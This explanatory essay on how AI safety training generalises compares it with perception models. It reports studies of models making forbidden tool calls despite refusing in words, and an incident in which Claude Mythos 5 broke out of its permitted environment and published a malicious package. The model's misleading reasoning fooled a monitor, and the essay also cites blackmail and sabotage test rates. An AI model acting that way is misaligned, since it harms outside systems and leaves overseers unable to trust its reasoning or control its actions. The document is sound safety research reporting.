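The tool versions named particular tools, so their wording may account for part of the gap. Command-R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but this low figure doesn't show that it was good at identifying harm. All of those calls were unsafe, and it also tended not to use tools for harmless work.

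Stronger models had the same fault in early 2026. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six in *Mind the GAP*, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and found that all of them sometimes refused in words but made the forbidden tool call anyway. With safety instructions, the models still did this in 219 of roughly 4,500 attempts to get them to misuse their tools.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests in text sometimes also reduces its harmful tool calls. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) trained several models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with answers. After training, three combinations of model and training method made fewer harmful tool calls and still made harmless ones. Two other models stopped calling tools on harmless requests. The researchers ran each combination only once.

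### Models that took the real internet for a simulation

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) analyses four incidents from 2026 in which a long task differed from what the model had been told. In each, Anthropic was testing a Claude model on a security exercise and told the model it had no internet access. A configuration error had left the connection open, and the models broke into real systems. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside machines installed it.

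Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic showed each tool output on its own to separate copies of the model, the copies judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems. In its written reasoning during the incident, the model clearly judged about 1% of the outputs to be real and described most of the rest as part of the simulation.

Training may have contributed. Many of Anthropic's training tasks are simulations, and the company suggests that its models may therefore tend to conclude that they are in a simulation when the evidence is unclear. This would resemble the flu model that was trained on summer patients and underestimated the chance of flu in winter.

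However, a wrong starting assumption can't fully explain the model's behavior. Anthropic replayed the point where the model was about to commit to the package, with stronger signs of a real system. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went outside its permitted environment about as often as before. Only an outright statement that the host was on the public internet reliably stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, and 40% if it came three turns earlier. Anthropic found no single root cause.

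Mythos 5's reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, which flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it could not. A monitor that relies on the model's account of events can fail when the model does.

Anthropic can reduce the behaviour by training on tasks that have no legitimate solution and rewarding the model for stopping. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, a version of Mythos 5 with more of this training averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. In a simulated copy of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about a third. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so the test is weak evidence about what they would do on real systems.

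### An operating domain that nobody can list

The developers of the pedestrian detector can list combinations of light, fog and road type and count the examples of each. Developers of a general assistant can't make a complete list of this kind. Kutasov and colleagues state that they can't list and train on every situation in which Claude might act badly. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never run a test exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. It has since added one, but that covers only one type of situation.

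Training on examples that resemble a known test can hide this problem. Kutasov and colleagues tested models in scenarios where they could reach their goals by blackmail or sabotage. Training on about 10,000 examples of a model declining similar opportunities lowered the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with 85 million tokens of such examples it fell to about 1%. Training on 3 million tokens of very different examples, in which the model advises a user facing a dilemma, worked equally well on these scenarios and better on a broader assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training had included scenarios like the test, almost never resorted to blackmail but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than later models.

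Variety therefore helps here, as varying coat colours does in simulated streets. Adding descriptions of tools to chat exercises improved behaviour in tool tasks, even though the exercises never required a tool, because the model can't then tie safe behaviour to a setting without tools. Examples alone may still not determine which principle a model learns. In a toy experiment on Anthropic's research blog, two models were taught different principles and then trained on the same statements about which cheeses they liked. One generalised to a preference for affordable things and the other to a preference for American things.

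Other lessons from perception apply less well to language models. Adding simulated fog to a street image doesn't change its label, but whether a request is harmful can depend on who is asking, what tools the model can use and local custom. Some users also search for wording that gets past a refusal, whereas fog isn't designed to exploit a detector's weaknesses. A low failure rate on a random sample of requests is therefore weak evidence of what a determined person can obtain from the model.

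Developers can still narrow what a particular product does. For a hospital assistant with two languages and four tools, a team can list and test the combinations it must handle. Ordinary code can also block forbidden tool calls, regardless of what the model infers about its situation. Cartagena and Teixeira found that such blocking did not make models attempt fewer forbidden calls, so the protection depends on the rules covering each call and the code successfully blocking it.
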